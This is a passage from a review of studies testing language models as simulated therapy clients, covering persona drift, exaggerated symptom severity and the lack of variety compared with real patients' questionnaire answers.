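The raters often disagreed about which replies were faulty, so the human scores are less reassuring than they look. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.46 for fit with the conversation and 0.28 for fit with the persona. Because most replies scored 0, alpha depends heavily on the few that didn't, which are the ones a developer needs to find. For fit with the conversation, no two raters (counting GPT-4 as one) agreed on more than a third of the replies that either had scored 2.

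Agreement was better, at 0.60, when three raters sorted replies from several models side by side. Vicuna-13B came first, followed by Llama3-German-8B, SauerkrautLM-8B and SauerkrautLM-1.5B. Compressing the 8B models to save memory caused no visible loss of quality, which is useful for a college that wants to run its own. Although the study appeared in January 2026, the models date from 2023 and 2024 and were small even then. The ranking is therefore of little use to anyone choosing a model now, and the test cases are more useful than the results.

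Each case also tests only one reply, and the chance of an error grows as a conversation gets longer. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which simulates patients in general practice, two senior physicians found 96.9% of the patients' turns consistent with the source record. If errors occur independently, a conversation with ten patient turns has a 73% chance of containing no errors at that rate. The physicians judged the patient's behaviour to fit the assigned persona in 87.5% of whole dialogues.

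### Fifty runs of the same patient

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, had real patients' scores to check their simulated clients against, which most studies of simulated clients lack. They wrote personas from five published case reports of women with eating disorders, leaving out the EDE-Q score given in each report. Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then played the patients.

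In the first experiment, the model played the patient and described three situations: her eating over the past week, a Friday night with pizza and leftover cake in the fridge, and a corporate lunch. It then filled in the EDE-Q in character. The researchers planned 50 separate runs for every combination of model, patient and level of detail in the persona, and completed nearly all of them. Three of the models also acted as observers, who read the description without seeing the persona and filled in the questionnaire as they thought the patient would.

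The scores barely varied. For five of the six models, the standard deviation was typically 2% to 4% of the mean. In 30% of cases, a model gave the same answer to a question in every run, even with the usual randomness in word choice.

The simulated scores were also too high. Averaged over the five patients, the overshoot ranged from 0.7 points for GPT OSS to 1.8 for Gemini on the six-point scale. The overall EDE-Q score is the mean of four subscales. The last two columns of this table show two of them, restraint (dieting and food rules) and concern about body shape. All the simulated scores come from the most detailed personas.

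| Patient | Real score | Simulated mean | Range across models | Simulated restraint | Simulated shape concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 5.25 | 5.31 | 4.91–5.68 | 5.27 | 5.48 |
| Bulimia after anorexia | 4.30 | 5.48 | 4.86–5.97 | 5.42 | 5.65 |
| Binge eating and night eating | 3.60 | 5.36 | 4.52–5.76 | 5.10 | 5.64 |
| Binge eating | 3.49 | 4.98 | 3.98–5.39 | 3.44 | 5.61 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.92 | 4.08–5.37 | 4.67 | 5.32 |

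The models got the severity of the most severe case about right and exaggerated it in the other four. The real scores span 2.6 points, but the simulated means span less than 0.6, so five quite different women appeared almost equally ill.

### The patient with purging disorder

The models did worst on the patient in the last row of the table, who has purging disorder. People with this disorder make themselves vomit, or purge in other ways, without binge eating. Her real score was 2.64. Claude gave her 4.08, GPT OSS 4.84, GPT 5.4 4.91, Gemini 5.12, DeepSeek 5.23 and Llama 5.37, so all six were too high, by 1.44 to 2.73 points.

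Claude's version is the mildest, but it is still more ill than either real patient with binge eating. Llama's version is more ill than the real patient with bulimia, who had the highest score of the five. Llama gave all five patients scores between 5.33 and 5.52.

Repeating the test would not have exposed the error, because Llama's simulated patient would score about 5.4 nearly every time. A developer who ran it 50 times could easily mistake that consistency for quality. The developer would need the published score to know that the answer should have been 2.6.

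Subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct the scores, because the one for bulimia was already about right. No other formula based on the overall score would work for every patient either, because the models put the patients in the wrong order. Four of the six models rated the woman with bulimia after anorexia as more ill than the woman with bulimia alone, although the first woman's real score was almost a point lower.

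### Why more detail made little difference

An obvious way to make a simulated client more consistent is to improve its persona. Haase and colleagues tested personas with three levels of detail. The full version was the published case description, with family background, trauma and social life. The middle version kept only what maintains the disorder, such as food rules, triggers for bingeing, body checking and moods. The shortest gave a diagnosis, age, gender, body mass index and the frequency of behaviours such as bingeing and purging.

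The level of detail explained 1% of the variation in scores, the patient being simulated explained 14%, and the model used explained 49%. Switching model suppliers could therefore change how ill a course's simulated patients seem more than rewriting their histories would.

The subscales suggest why. Restraint scores mostly fit the case, falling to 3.44 for the woman who binges without dieting, but concern about shape and weight is close to the maximum for every client. The models apparently associate any eating disorder with extreme unhappiness about one's body, so the diagnosis alone is enough to produce high scores. Extra paragraphs about the patient's parents do not change the inflated answers, though such detail may still make a client sound more real. Haase and colleagues call the pattern selective stereotyping and conclude that developers need to ground the simulation in individual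 symptoms. That seems right, but they did not test it.

As a control, four of the models also played a healthy 25-year-old woman who answered the same questions, and she scored between 0.00 and 0.27. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that models give high scores to anyone who talks about food. So the models can play someone who is well or very ill, but they struggle with the cases in between, which Haase and colleagues call the "missing middle". Without any persona, the same four models' scores ranged from 0.17 for GPT 5.4 to 5.45 for Gemini.

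It is less clear how far this overshoot extends. The models came much closer on a questionnaire about how much the disorder interferes with daily life. The patient with purging disorder really scored 31 out of 48, while GPT 5.4 scored 31.9 and the highest model scored 38.3. On a third questionnaire, given for the woman with bulimia after anorexia, Llama was almost 14 points too low and Gemini almost 20 too high. The overshoot is therefore strongest on questions about body image, and it may be smaller for depression, which has no equivalent stereotype about weight. The test also covered only five patients, all women, and had no comparison with actors playing them from the same descriptions, who might also exaggerate.

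### Can model observers confirm the overshoot?

The observers' scores averaged 5.15, almost as high as the patients' own average of 5.20. Haase and colleagues take this as evidence that the exaggeration is in the descriptions themselves and not just in how the models fill in questionnaires. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the observers were three of the same models. A model that associates every eating disorder with hatred of one's body may rate a story about skipping lunch as showing that hatred, even if the story doesn't mention it.

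The observers also agreed poorly with each other, with agreement ranging from 0.14 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On average, Gemini scored the same descriptions 0.43 points higher than GPT 5.4. Clinicians could show which scores are more accurate by scoring the descriptions without knowing the diagnosis. The study's only clinical check was by a psychologist on the research team, who found the descriptions realistic even though the scores were badly off, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on ratings of realism.

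The main finding doesn't depend on the observers, though. The simulated patients' own answers overshot the real patients' own answers on the same questionnaire.

### A small drift upwards

In the second experiment, five of the models answered nine scripted questions about the same three situations and filled in the EDE-Q after every third answer. Each combination of model and situation ran 20 times. Between the first questionnaire and the last, scores rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points for four models and fell by 0.09 for GPT OSS, a drop small enough to be due to chance. For someone who already scores above 5, a rise of 0.2 is clinically trivial, but it moves the score further from the truth, so talking for longer doesn't correct the exaggeration.

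Most of the rise was in restraint, where Gemini gained 0.74 points. Scores for concern about shape and weight had little room to rise. The questions may also have contributed. They were meant to be neutral, but one was about the "urges or rules" the patient notices and another was about the pressure to seem normal at lunch. A patient who has just spent several minutes describing her food rules might reasonably report more of them, so some of the change may not be drift.

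### Steady answers, fading symptoms

Simulated people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) changed in the opposite direction, at least to an observer. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play people with low, moderate or high symptoms and talk about their working day for 18 turns. The simulated person filled in an ADHD questionnaire at three points, and three models acting as observers scored the conversation on the observer version. Both versions are scored from 0 to 36.

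| Level of symptoms | Score given by | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Simulated person | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| High | Observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | Simulated person | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate | Observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

The simulated people kept describing themselves in the same way while showing fewer and fewer symptoms. If Gareth behaved like this, his PHQ-9 score would be the same at the start and end of a session, but a trainee would hear his mood improve. Trainees don't see the questionnaire, so a developer who checks stability only by asking the client about himself would miss the change that trainees hear.

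Steady answers are also easy to explain because the persona is still in the text the model receives, and a direct question about attention, unlike ordinary conversation, points the model to the relevant line. Nearly every question in the eating-disorder study was about food, which may be why the symptoms did not fade.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues compared free chat with fixed questions in a later study, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), in which five models each played students in conversations of nine exchanges. When another model chatted freely with a student with a high level of symptoms, the observers' score fell by 4.0 points. When the student answered fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, it fell by 0.1. The fixed questions may have kept the score steady by repeatedly giving the student something to be distracted or disorganised about. The researchers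 accept this, and say that the falling scores don't prove the model has lost the persona.

The same study casts doubt on the self-descriptions. The models gave themselves an average ADHD score of 18.2 when told only "You are a student", almost the same as the 18.0 they gave when playing someone with moderate symptoms. The observers gave these ordinary students 4.4. A model's questionnaire answers can therefore be stable but bear little relation to how its character behaves.

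There is better reason to trust the observers here than in the eating-disorder study, because five psychologists scored 20 of the written accounts from *Stable Personas* and their averages closely matched the models'. But each account was a one-off description of a working day, not a conversation. In the conversations, agreement between the model observers fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, so the scores are least certain at the end, where they have dropped most.

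### Reminding the model who it is

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tried to stop the simulated client's ADHD symptoms from fading in four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. Four model judges scored each block of four turns for ADHD symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 in the first block to 7.6 in the last.

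The other speaker had instructions to keep the conversation on lectures, group work and homework, so a change of subject can't easily explain a fall that large. Part of the fall may come from a high start, because a student asked about the school day may list most of their difficulties in the first two replies and have little new to add. Real clients do that too, but someone who loses track of the conversation and interrupts should keep doing so after listing their difficulties.

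The simplest remedy was a two-sentence reminder to act in line with the persona, given three times, and scores ended at 10.9. Repeating the whole persona on the same schedule worked somewhat better, with scores ending at 13.2, but it helped mostly in the blocks right after each repeat. In the best method, a separate monitoring model compared the latest scores with those from the first block and wrote a short correction to fit the situation, such as to show more restlessness. Scores in that conversation ended at 18.9, and after the first two blocks they declined 87% more slowly than with no help.

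The 87% figure calls for caution because the monitor guided the student using the same 18 questions that the judges used for scoring. The monitor also treated the first block as the target, so if the student started out too ill, it would keep them too ill. Combined with Haase and colleagues' results, this means that a developer who fixes fading before checking severity could keep the patient's illness exaggerated for the whole session.

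### Training a model to be consistent

Training, unlike reminders, changes the model itself. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained the model to stay consistent. They needed to score consistency to do this, so they defined three measures. In each, a model judge, J, gives 1 if two things are consistent and 0 if they aren't.

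Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the client's T replies, r₁ to r_T, with the persona, P, and takes the average:

C_prompt = (1/T) × Σ J(P, r_t)

Line-to-line consistency compares each reply after the first with all the earlier ones. A single conflict is enough to make that reply count as 0:

C_line = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(r_i, r_t), where i is any reply before t

Question-and-answer consistency uses K multiple-choice questions that the judge writes from the persona. The model answers them as the client at each point in the conversation, and the judge compares each answer, â, with the correct one, a:

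C_Q&A = (1/(T × K)) × Σ Σ J(a_k, â_t,k)

Suppose Gareth gives four replies: he drives a van, he doesn't drink, he wakes at four, and he has four cans most nights. The second contradicts his persona, so prompt-to-line consistency is 3/4, or 0.75. The fourth contradicts the second, so line-to-line consistency is 2/3, or 0.67. If he instead says in the fourth reply that he never touches alcohol, prompt-to-line consistency falls to 0.5, but line-to-line consistency rises to 1, because the two replies that contradict his persona agree with each other. Abdulhai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two of their models, where prompt-to-line consistency fell and line-to-line consistency rose as conversations got longer.

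The third measure has the same weakness as the ADHD questionnaires. The model has access to the persona when it answers, so a good score may only show that it can look up the answers in it.

The researchers tested the measures on models playing a student, a chat partner and a patient in therapy, with patient personas written by GPT-4o-mini. Llama-8B scored 0.657 for prompt-to-line consistency as the patient. In a small check, larger models did no better in this role, with Llama-70B at 0.639 and Qwen3-32B at 0.459, although both scored about 0.95 or more as the student. Either the patient role is harder to play consistently, or consistency in that role is harder to judge.

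Llama-8B was then trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning. It played the patient through whole conversations, the judge scored each reply against the persona, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. Prompt-to-line consistency, the share of replies the judge found consistent with the persona, rose from 0.657 to 0.904. Training the model directly on the collected conversations instead lowered it to 0.561.

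This is a large gain, but the training directly targeted this measure and used the same judge. The judge agreed with human raters on 88% of patient replies, more often than the humans agreed with each other (75%). But the raters were members of the public recruited online, and they were deciding only whether a line fitted a description. Nobody checked whether the trained patients had the right severity, whether clinicians found them believable, or whether trainees learned anything from them. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models should not be used in therapy or education without rigorous validation and human oversight.

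### When the client ought to change

The judge saw each reply by itself, without the preceding conversation. One of the patients was Henry, a construction manager who hid his feelings behind jokes and thought talking about them was a waste of time. He brushed the therapist off for several turns, but the therapist kept gently asking what he was afraid of, and he finally said he worried people would find out he was "not as put together as I pretend to be". The judge marked that reply as inconsistent with his persona.

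In a counselling course, the moment when Henry stops joking might be the best of the session. Training on scores like these teaches a model to keep him joking however well the therapist does, which would make him very consistent but useless for practice. Gareth is supposed to hide his drinking from anyone who hasn't listened to him, so "I don't drink" may be a faithful reply early on, but a judge who compares it with the facts in his persona could mark it as an error. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats identity as fixed and may penalise justified changes. Systems that track the client's state of mind can at least specify which changes are allowed.

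The other experiments avoid the problem by removing the counselling. Haase and colleagues used a script, and the ADHD studies used a listener who asks simple questions and tries not to influence the speaker. This is a sensible way to measure drift, because it is easier to attribute a change to drift when nobody was trying to cause it. But trainees try to cause change, and sometimes make things worse by accident. A simulated client that stays consistent with a neutral listener might still change too easily as soon as a trainee offers advice.

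A better test would run Gareth 50 times with a skilled counsellor and 50 times with one who lectures him, and have clinicians score the transcripts. Variation within each set would show how stable he is, and the difference between the sets would show how responsive he is to the counsellor.

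## Symptom answers compared with those of real patients

Gareth might respond realistically to good and bad counselling yet have the same symptoms as every other simulated client on the course. To judge how much simulated clients should differ, researchers need answers to the same questions from many real people. Depression is a good place to start because a large American health survey has given the PHQ-9 to tens of thousands of adults and published their answers to each question. *The Average Patient* compares those answers with the ones 17 language models give when playing depressed people.

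### Why the totals have to match

If a researcher compared 100 simulated clients, most scoring above 20, with 100 members of the public, most scoring below 5, the groups would differ on every question, but mainly because the simulated clients were much more ill. This would happen in practice because models overshoot symptom severity.

The total also limits how much people's answers can differ. Only one set of answers adds up to 27, so any two people with that total gave identical answers, whereas tens of thousands of sets add up to 13. A group of very severe clients will therefore look uniform whoever plays them, and a fair comparison is between simulated clients and real people with the same total, such as 18.

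Diversity, the average item-by-item difference between two people with the same total, t, can be written as:

D(t) = E[ Σ |X_k − X′_k| ]

Here X_k and X′_k are the two people's answers to question k, and E means the average over many randomly chosen pairs.

Three clients can each have a PHQ-9 total of 18 but different symptoms. Ann answers 2 to all nine questions. Bill answers 3 to six questions and 0 to the other three, so his answers differ from Ann's by 1 on six questions and by 2 on three, for a total difference of 12. Cath also answers 3 to six questions and 0 to three, but her zeros are on questions where Bill answered 3. Her answers differ from Bill's by 3 on six questions, for a total difference of 18. If every client gave the same answers as Ann, the diversity would be 0.

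The measure scores each question separately and adds up the results, so it depends only on how often people give each answer and can't show which symptoms occur together. If half the clients answer 0 about sleep and half answer 3, two of them will differ by 1.5 on that question on average, whether or not the clients who sleep badly are also tired. The researchers therefore also checked which symptoms occurred together.

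### More symptoms, and milder ones

Each model filled in the PHQ-9 450 times. In 50 runs it answered as an ordinary adult with no mental-health condition. In the other 400 it played someone with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression, based on a one-sentence persona naming the severity. Half of these 400 runs included a warning that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration. The real answers came from 41,714 adults surveyed between 2005 and 2023.

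The table gives the typical (median) result across the models, next to real people with the same totals.

| PHQ-9 total | Symptoms per person, real | Symptoms per person, simulated | Difference between two people, real | Difference between two people, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| 10–14 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| 15–19 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| 20–27 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 1.1 |

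Two real people with the same moderate total differ by almost nine points in their symptom answers, while two simulated people differ by little more than one. The simulated people reach their totals with more symptoms at a lower intensity. Only seven of the 17 models produced enough forms with totals of 5–9 to appear in the first row, although all had played people with mild depression.

Among people with totals from 15 to 24, the models answered "not at all" at most 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for real people with the same totals. At least 99% of the simulated people had all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with about half of the real people.

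The suicide question matters most for training. In the same range, 43% of real people reported some thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Across the 17 models, between 60% and 100% of simulated clients did, and the figure was above 90% for nine models. A trainee who met only these clients would rarely hear a truthful "no" from a seriously depressed client.

The way symptoms occurred together was also less realistic. For example, among real people with the same total score, those who sleep badly also tend to be tired. That link was weaker in all 17 models.

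Members of the public who score 18 may not resemble patients, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 2,359 older adults in rural China whom doctors had enrolled in a depression trial. These patients were even less likely to have all nine symptoms than Americans with the same totals (2.5% against 5.0%), and their answers varied 3.2 to 8.2 times as much as those of the simulated patients.

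The result extends beyond depression. Across questionnaires on anxiety, distress, bodily symptoms, obsessions, trauma and eating disorders, real people's answers varied between 1.5 and 11 times as much as those of simulated people with the same total score. The gap was smallest on a six-question trauma scale and largest on the PHQ-9, where GPT-5.2 was the least varied model. The models sometimes left out too many symptoms on the bodily-symptom questionnaire, where only 21% of simulated people reported fainting spells, compared with 76% of real people with the same totals. The models seem to report only the symptoms that are typical of a condition.

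### An information budget

*The Average Patient* offers an explanation in two parts. The first is an inequality that limits how much a set of simulated people can differ. It measures variety as entropy, written H and counted in bits. A choice between two equally likely answers has one bit of entropy, and a choice between four has two. If P is the persona and X is the completed questionnaire, then:

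H(X) ≤ I(P; X) + Σ H(X_k | P) ≤ H(P) + Σ H(X_k | P)

I(P; X) measures how much information about the persona shows up in the answers. H(X_k | P) measures how unpredictable the answer to question k remains once the persona is fixed. Simulated people can differ only because their personas differ in ways that change the answers, or because the model gives different answers for the same persona from one run to the next.

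A persona that names one of four severities adds at most two bits of variation to the answers, and any further variation has to come from randomness in the model's output. This randomness was small. For a given severity, the models' answers to a question had an average entropy of 0.29 to 0.73 bits, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real people with the same total scores. Over nine questions, 0.29 bits each adds up to 2.6 bits, equivalent to about six equally likely ways of filling in the form. The most varied model had the equivalent of at most 97 ways, and real people had between about 1,300 and 12,500. These figures are approximate because the researchers estimated them from only 50 forms at each severity.

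The inequality holds for every possible simulator, so no experiment could refute it. Developers can use it to see where more variety could come from, but it is only an upper limit. A persona may contain plenty of information that has no effect on the symptoms the model generates.

### The average patient

The second part, which the researchers call the average-patient hypothesis, can be wrong. Under this hypothesis, a model answers each question at the level typical of the condition and severity it has been given. If ℓ_k(s) is that level for question k and severity s, the model chooses it with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small.

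All nine PHQ-9 questions are about core symptoms of depression, so the hypothesis predicts the same score on each, which is 1 for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. The totals would then be 9, 18 and 27. The totals of 9 and 27 are at the top of the mild and severe ranges, but 18 is well above the moderate range, which ends at 14. This would explain how Gareth, who is described in his persona as moderately depressed, could score 16.

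The typical totals were 12 for mild, 17 for moderate, 21 for moderately severe and 25 for severe depression. The prediction was close for moderate and severe depression but too low for mild. The researchers also asked ten of the models one question at a time and looked at the probability of each possible answer. The predicted level was the most likely answer to 63% to 85% of questions, compared with 48% to 56% for real people. The models therefore had a strong tendency to answer as the hypothesis predicts, but with many exceptions.

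The pattern largely remained when the persona left out the severity and described only the effect on daily life, such as missed work and unanswered messages. This suggests that the models were not only matching words such as "moderate" to the middle of a scale.

Another defence of the models is that "mild depression" may mean a diagnosis, which would make a total of 12 reasonable because it is above the threshold of 10. But when the researchers described only a mild effect on daily life, with no diagnosis, the two models they tested still gave typical totals of 12 and 13. The defence may explain some of the overshoot, but it doesn't explain the lack of variety, because every comparison of variety is between people with the same total.

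### People who pretend

Perhaps anyone who imitates a patient produces a stereotype. Psychologists who study faked illness can check this by asking healthy people to feign a disorder and comparing their answers with those of patients. *The Average Patient* uses public data from one such study of university students. Of these students, 69 had been injured, psychologically or physically, 46 were uninjured and answered honestly, and 39 were uninjured but pretended to have been injured to get money off their tuition. All of them filled in a questionnaire on 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress, each scored from 0 to 4.

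People pretending to be injured answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, and the data are compatible with no difference. When the 17 models played a truly injured student, they all answered "not at all" at most 0.37 times as often as the real injured students, and 14 of them did so less than 0.2 times as often. The people pretending also didn't exaggerate, as their totals were about the same as the injured students', whereas 15 of the 17 models gave higher totals when told to fake an injury than when told to play a truly injured student.

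People can therefore feign an illness and still leave out some of its symptoms. The comparison is limited, though, because it included only 39 pretenders. The models' totals were also so high that even genuine patients with those totals had few zeros, which makes the ratios look large. In percentage points, only one model's shortfall was clearly larger than the pretenders'. The pretenders were students seeking a tuition discount, not standardised patients. An actor working from a script that lists nine symptoms might portray all nine, but no study has tested actors this way.

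### Remedies that helped a little

A training client would normally be built from more than one sentence, so the researchers tested whether a better persona solves the problem. They tried several changes on seven of the models. Two of the changes used personas from published projects, TalkDep and CACTUS. TalkDep has descriptions of 12 depressed characters, each 300 to 580 words long, written with three clinical psychologists. CACTUS has intake forms for counselling clients, and the researchers used 400 of them.

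This table gives medians across the seven models. The first column of figures shows variation as a percentage of the variation among real people with the same totals. The second shows how often people with totals from 15 to 24 answered "not at all", excluding the suicide question. The last shows how often the total fell in the severity range the researchers asked for.

| What the model received | Variation (%) | "Not at all" (%) | Right severity range (%) |
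|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence naming the severity | 16 | 0.0 | 39 |
| Severity and a biography | 23 | 0.0 | 47 |
| Severity and a reminder that people differ | 29 | 0.1 | 48 |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35 | 0.2 | 68 |
| CACTUS intake form | 39 | 1.1 | – |
| TalkDep persona | 41 | 0.0 | – |
| Five real answer sheets as examples | 48 | 0.5 | 83 |
| Real people | 100 | 9.9 | – |

The biography, which gave a name, age, job and source of stress, did little to make the answers more varied. The information budget explains this, because telling the model that a person drives a van barely affects how it answers a question about appetite. The published personas did better, but when the researchers tried them on all 17 models, real people's answers were still 1.6 to 4.8 times as varied as the simulated ones. Adding each CACTUS client's negative thoughts and thinking errors did not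 help.

Giving the models real answer sheets as examples produced the best results on both variation and severity. But the middle column shows that even with five of these examples, the models hardly ever gave a seriously depressed person a symptom-free area of life. A developer who looked only at the variation figure would wrongly think the problem was half solved.

The published personas changed the answers about suicide more than anything else. Among TalkDep characters with total scores from 15 to 24, between 32% and 72% had suicidal thoughts, depending on the model, a range that includes the rate among real patients. For clients built from CACTUS forms, the range was 0% to 20%, so a course that used those forms could make suicidal thoughts too rare.

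Bigger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-4.1's answers varied less than GPT-4.1-mini's, which varied less than those of GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of the three. Letting a model reason before answering sometimes made severity much more accurate. The share of totals in the right range rose from 52% to 98% for GPT-5-mini and from 49% to 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But simulated clients with the same total still gave answers that were much too similar, so a developer can fix overshoot without fixing the lack of diversity.

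### Giving the client a real person's symptoms

The researchers also interviewed the simulated clients, since filling in forms is not their purpose. The interviews followed a fixed script that covered each of the nine symptoms in turn, and the simulated patient answered in one to three sentences. Another language model then read the transcript and filled in the PHQ-9 for the patient.

When the persona named only a severity, the rater found all eight non-suicidal symptoms in at least 97.5% of interviews. Five graduate students who rated some of the transcripts agreed. They found all eight symptoms in every one of the 14 interviews of this kind that they read. (The uniformity also makes such patients a poor test for an AI interviewer.)

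The researchers then gave five of the models a real person's answers from the health survey, which showed how often the person had each of nine symptoms. They instructed the models to treat these answers as private background and never recite them as a list. The answers established what was wrong with the patient, so the models now only had to determine how the patient would talk about it.

Giving the simulated patients real patients' symptom profiles worked much better than anything else the researchers tried. Two simulated patients with real profiles differed by 3.3 to 4.9 points on the eight non-suicidal symptoms, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 points when the same models were given only a severity level. The simulated patients showed half to two thirds of the variation in the profiles themselves. Raters marked about 85% of the symptoms absent from the profiles as absent. The presence or absence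 of suicidal thoughts matched the profile in every interview with the four models for which the researchers could check.

The patients with real profiles were able to say no when asked the same questions, so a script that asks about every symptom does not by itself lead every patient to agree.

Haase and colleagues had recommended basing simulated eating-disorder patients on individual symptoms but had not tested the idea. These interviews are good evidence for the same approach in depression, though it is only a partial remedy because the models still tended to exaggerate mild symptoms. When the profile listed a symptom as present on "several days", the graduate students rated it as more frequent in 75% of cases. The model rater did so in 91%, so part of the exaggeration comes from the simulated patients' answers and part from the model rating them.

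For Gareth, a developer could search the survey for a respondent with a total of 12 who sleeps badly, is always tired, has no thoughts of suicide and eats normally, and add that person's nine answers to his persona. Nobody has tested whether the client still follows such a profile when the prompt also includes a biography, a drinking problem and rules about trust. The interviewer was also neutral and asked about every symptom. A trainee may never mention appetite, and the client then must not volunteer a complaint about it.

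If a course can't use real people's answers, a statistical model of the survey can generate artificial ones. Profiles made this way restored about as much variety in the interviews as real answers did. However, the model used a single underlying severity to generate all nine symptoms, so the profiles lost the real tendency of bodily symptoms, such as poor sleep and tiredness, to occur together.

Other evidence suggests that real information about individuals helps. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* had models answer a staff survey and found that their answers varied less than the staff's. Adding what people had said in interviews increased the variety for some models, including Claude and GPT, and the interviews mattered more than demographic details. *Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* (2026) builds personas from the posts of Italian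 Reddit users who reported depression or anxiety. Unlike questionnaires, posts capture a person's own voice. But people seldom write online about symptoms they don't have, so the model would probably still have to guess at those.

Software outside the model can also block a simulated client's answers. In the interviews that specified only a severity, a cloud company's safety filter removed 79% of the answers that one model, Llama 3.3, gave to the question about suicide. In a direct test, the filter also blocked a patient who denied suicidal thoughts by repeating the words of the question. A course that uses a commercial service should check that its simulated clients can answer this question.

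### A population that doesn't exist

A developer might instead describe who the client is and leave the severity of their illness to the model. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) tested this with four inexpensive models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7. The personas covered 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and did not mention depression. For each combination, each model answered the PHQ-8 questionnaire 60 times, half from a clinician's description and half from a self-description, for a total of 28,800 responses. The instructions asked for answers that were statistically likely for that group in the United States. The PHQ-8 is scored from 0 to 24 and leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts.

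In every group that Keough could compare with the health survey, the simulated people's average symptom scores were too high, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. This is a large error, because real averages are about 2 to 4. The biggest gap, 5.5 points, was for people on low incomes. The persona for that group was on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), and the gap shrinks to 4.2 when the real people in the comparison are also on Medicaid.

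Some of the excess may be legitimate. Interviewers asked the real people the questions aloud, which probably made them admit to less, and a prompt that sounds like a clinic tends to produce higher scores than a household survey. Keough estimates that 1.4 to 2.4 points of the average 4.0-point excess would remain if the comparison were with patients at a family doctor's.

The spread of scores, like the average, was unrealistic. About 18% of simulated people reached the diagnostic threshold of 10, compared with 7.5% of real adults. More than half scored between 5 and 9, compared with only 15% of real adults. None of 14,400 responses reached 20, although about one real adult in 170 scores that high. These figures exclude transgender personas because the survey offers no benchmark for them.

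The simulation also distorted the differences between groups. In the survey, Black Americans scored 0.33 points higher than white Americans, and Hispanic Americans scored 0.24 points higher. Neither gap appeared in the simulation. The gap between people with low and high incomes more than doubled, from 2.0 points in the survey to 4.75 in the simulation. This may be the most worrying result for a counselling course, because a trainee could conclude that poverty and depression nearly always go together.

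In Keough's data, two responses to the same prompt fell in different severity ranges about a third of the time, and about one pair in five fell on opposite sides of the threshold of 10. The responses differed by less than two points on average, but so many were near a boundary that a small change often crossed it. These results are therefore compatible with Haase and colleagues' finding that simulated patients hardly change from run to run.

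None of this is visible in a single case. Diagnosing depression requires low mood or loss of interest, and 97% of the simulated people who scored 10 or more had at least one of those on more than half the days. This check is easy to pass, since about 90% would have passed if the model had chosen its answer to each question independently. Still, a reviewer who looks for contradictions in one client at a time could approve them all.

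The audit's findings matter much less for teaching than for using simulated people to estimate how common depression is. Teachers don't need a representative sample of the public, and they can ask for a severe case when they want one. The audit also doesn't measure diversity in the sense used above, because the models answered repeatedly from a single description of each group. *The Average Patient* notes that an earlier version of the audit claimed that simulated scores vary too little, and that Keough withdrew that result.

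### The same total can mean something else

Shen and Han (2026) asked whether the questions work the same way for simulated people as for real ones. They gave severity personas to four open-weight models (which anyone can download), had them answer the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 (a seven-question anxiety scale), and compared the results with national survey data. *The Average Patient* summarises their workshop paper, *The Reliability Illusion in Synthetic Patients*.

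The simulated answers were highly consistent with each other, which psychologists usually take as a sign of a reliable questionnaire. However, a model that answers every question at the same level will also score very well on consistency. The answers failed a stricter test called scalar invariance, which requires equally depressed people to give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Without scalar invariance, the same total score can stand for different degrees of depression in simulated and real people. Most of the PHQ-9 questions also showed differential item functioning, meaning that simulated and real people with the same overall level of depression tended to answer them differently.

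*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* found a similar mismatch on another depression questionnaire, the CES-D, with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude. Some questions worked differently for simulated men and women, but not in the way they do for real men and women.

These analyses compare average answers, so they can miss it when simulated clients' answers vary less than real ones. Suppose that, among people with a total score of 14, half of the real clients answer 0 about sleep and half answer 3, while the simulated clients are evenly split between 1 and 2. Both groups average 1.5, so the question would appear to work equally well in each. A trainee would notice the difference, because every simulated client would have some trouble sleeping and half of the real ones would have none.

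### Does sameness harm trainees?

The lack of variety is well established, at least for the models tested, but its effect on trainees is a guess. *The Average Patient* cites a randomised study in which practice with simulated clients changed novices' skills, and infers that the quality of the simulation affects the people who train on it. The study is evidence that practice matters, but showing that variety matters would require a trial that gave some trainees uniform clients and others varied ones, then compared how well each group identified a new client's problems.

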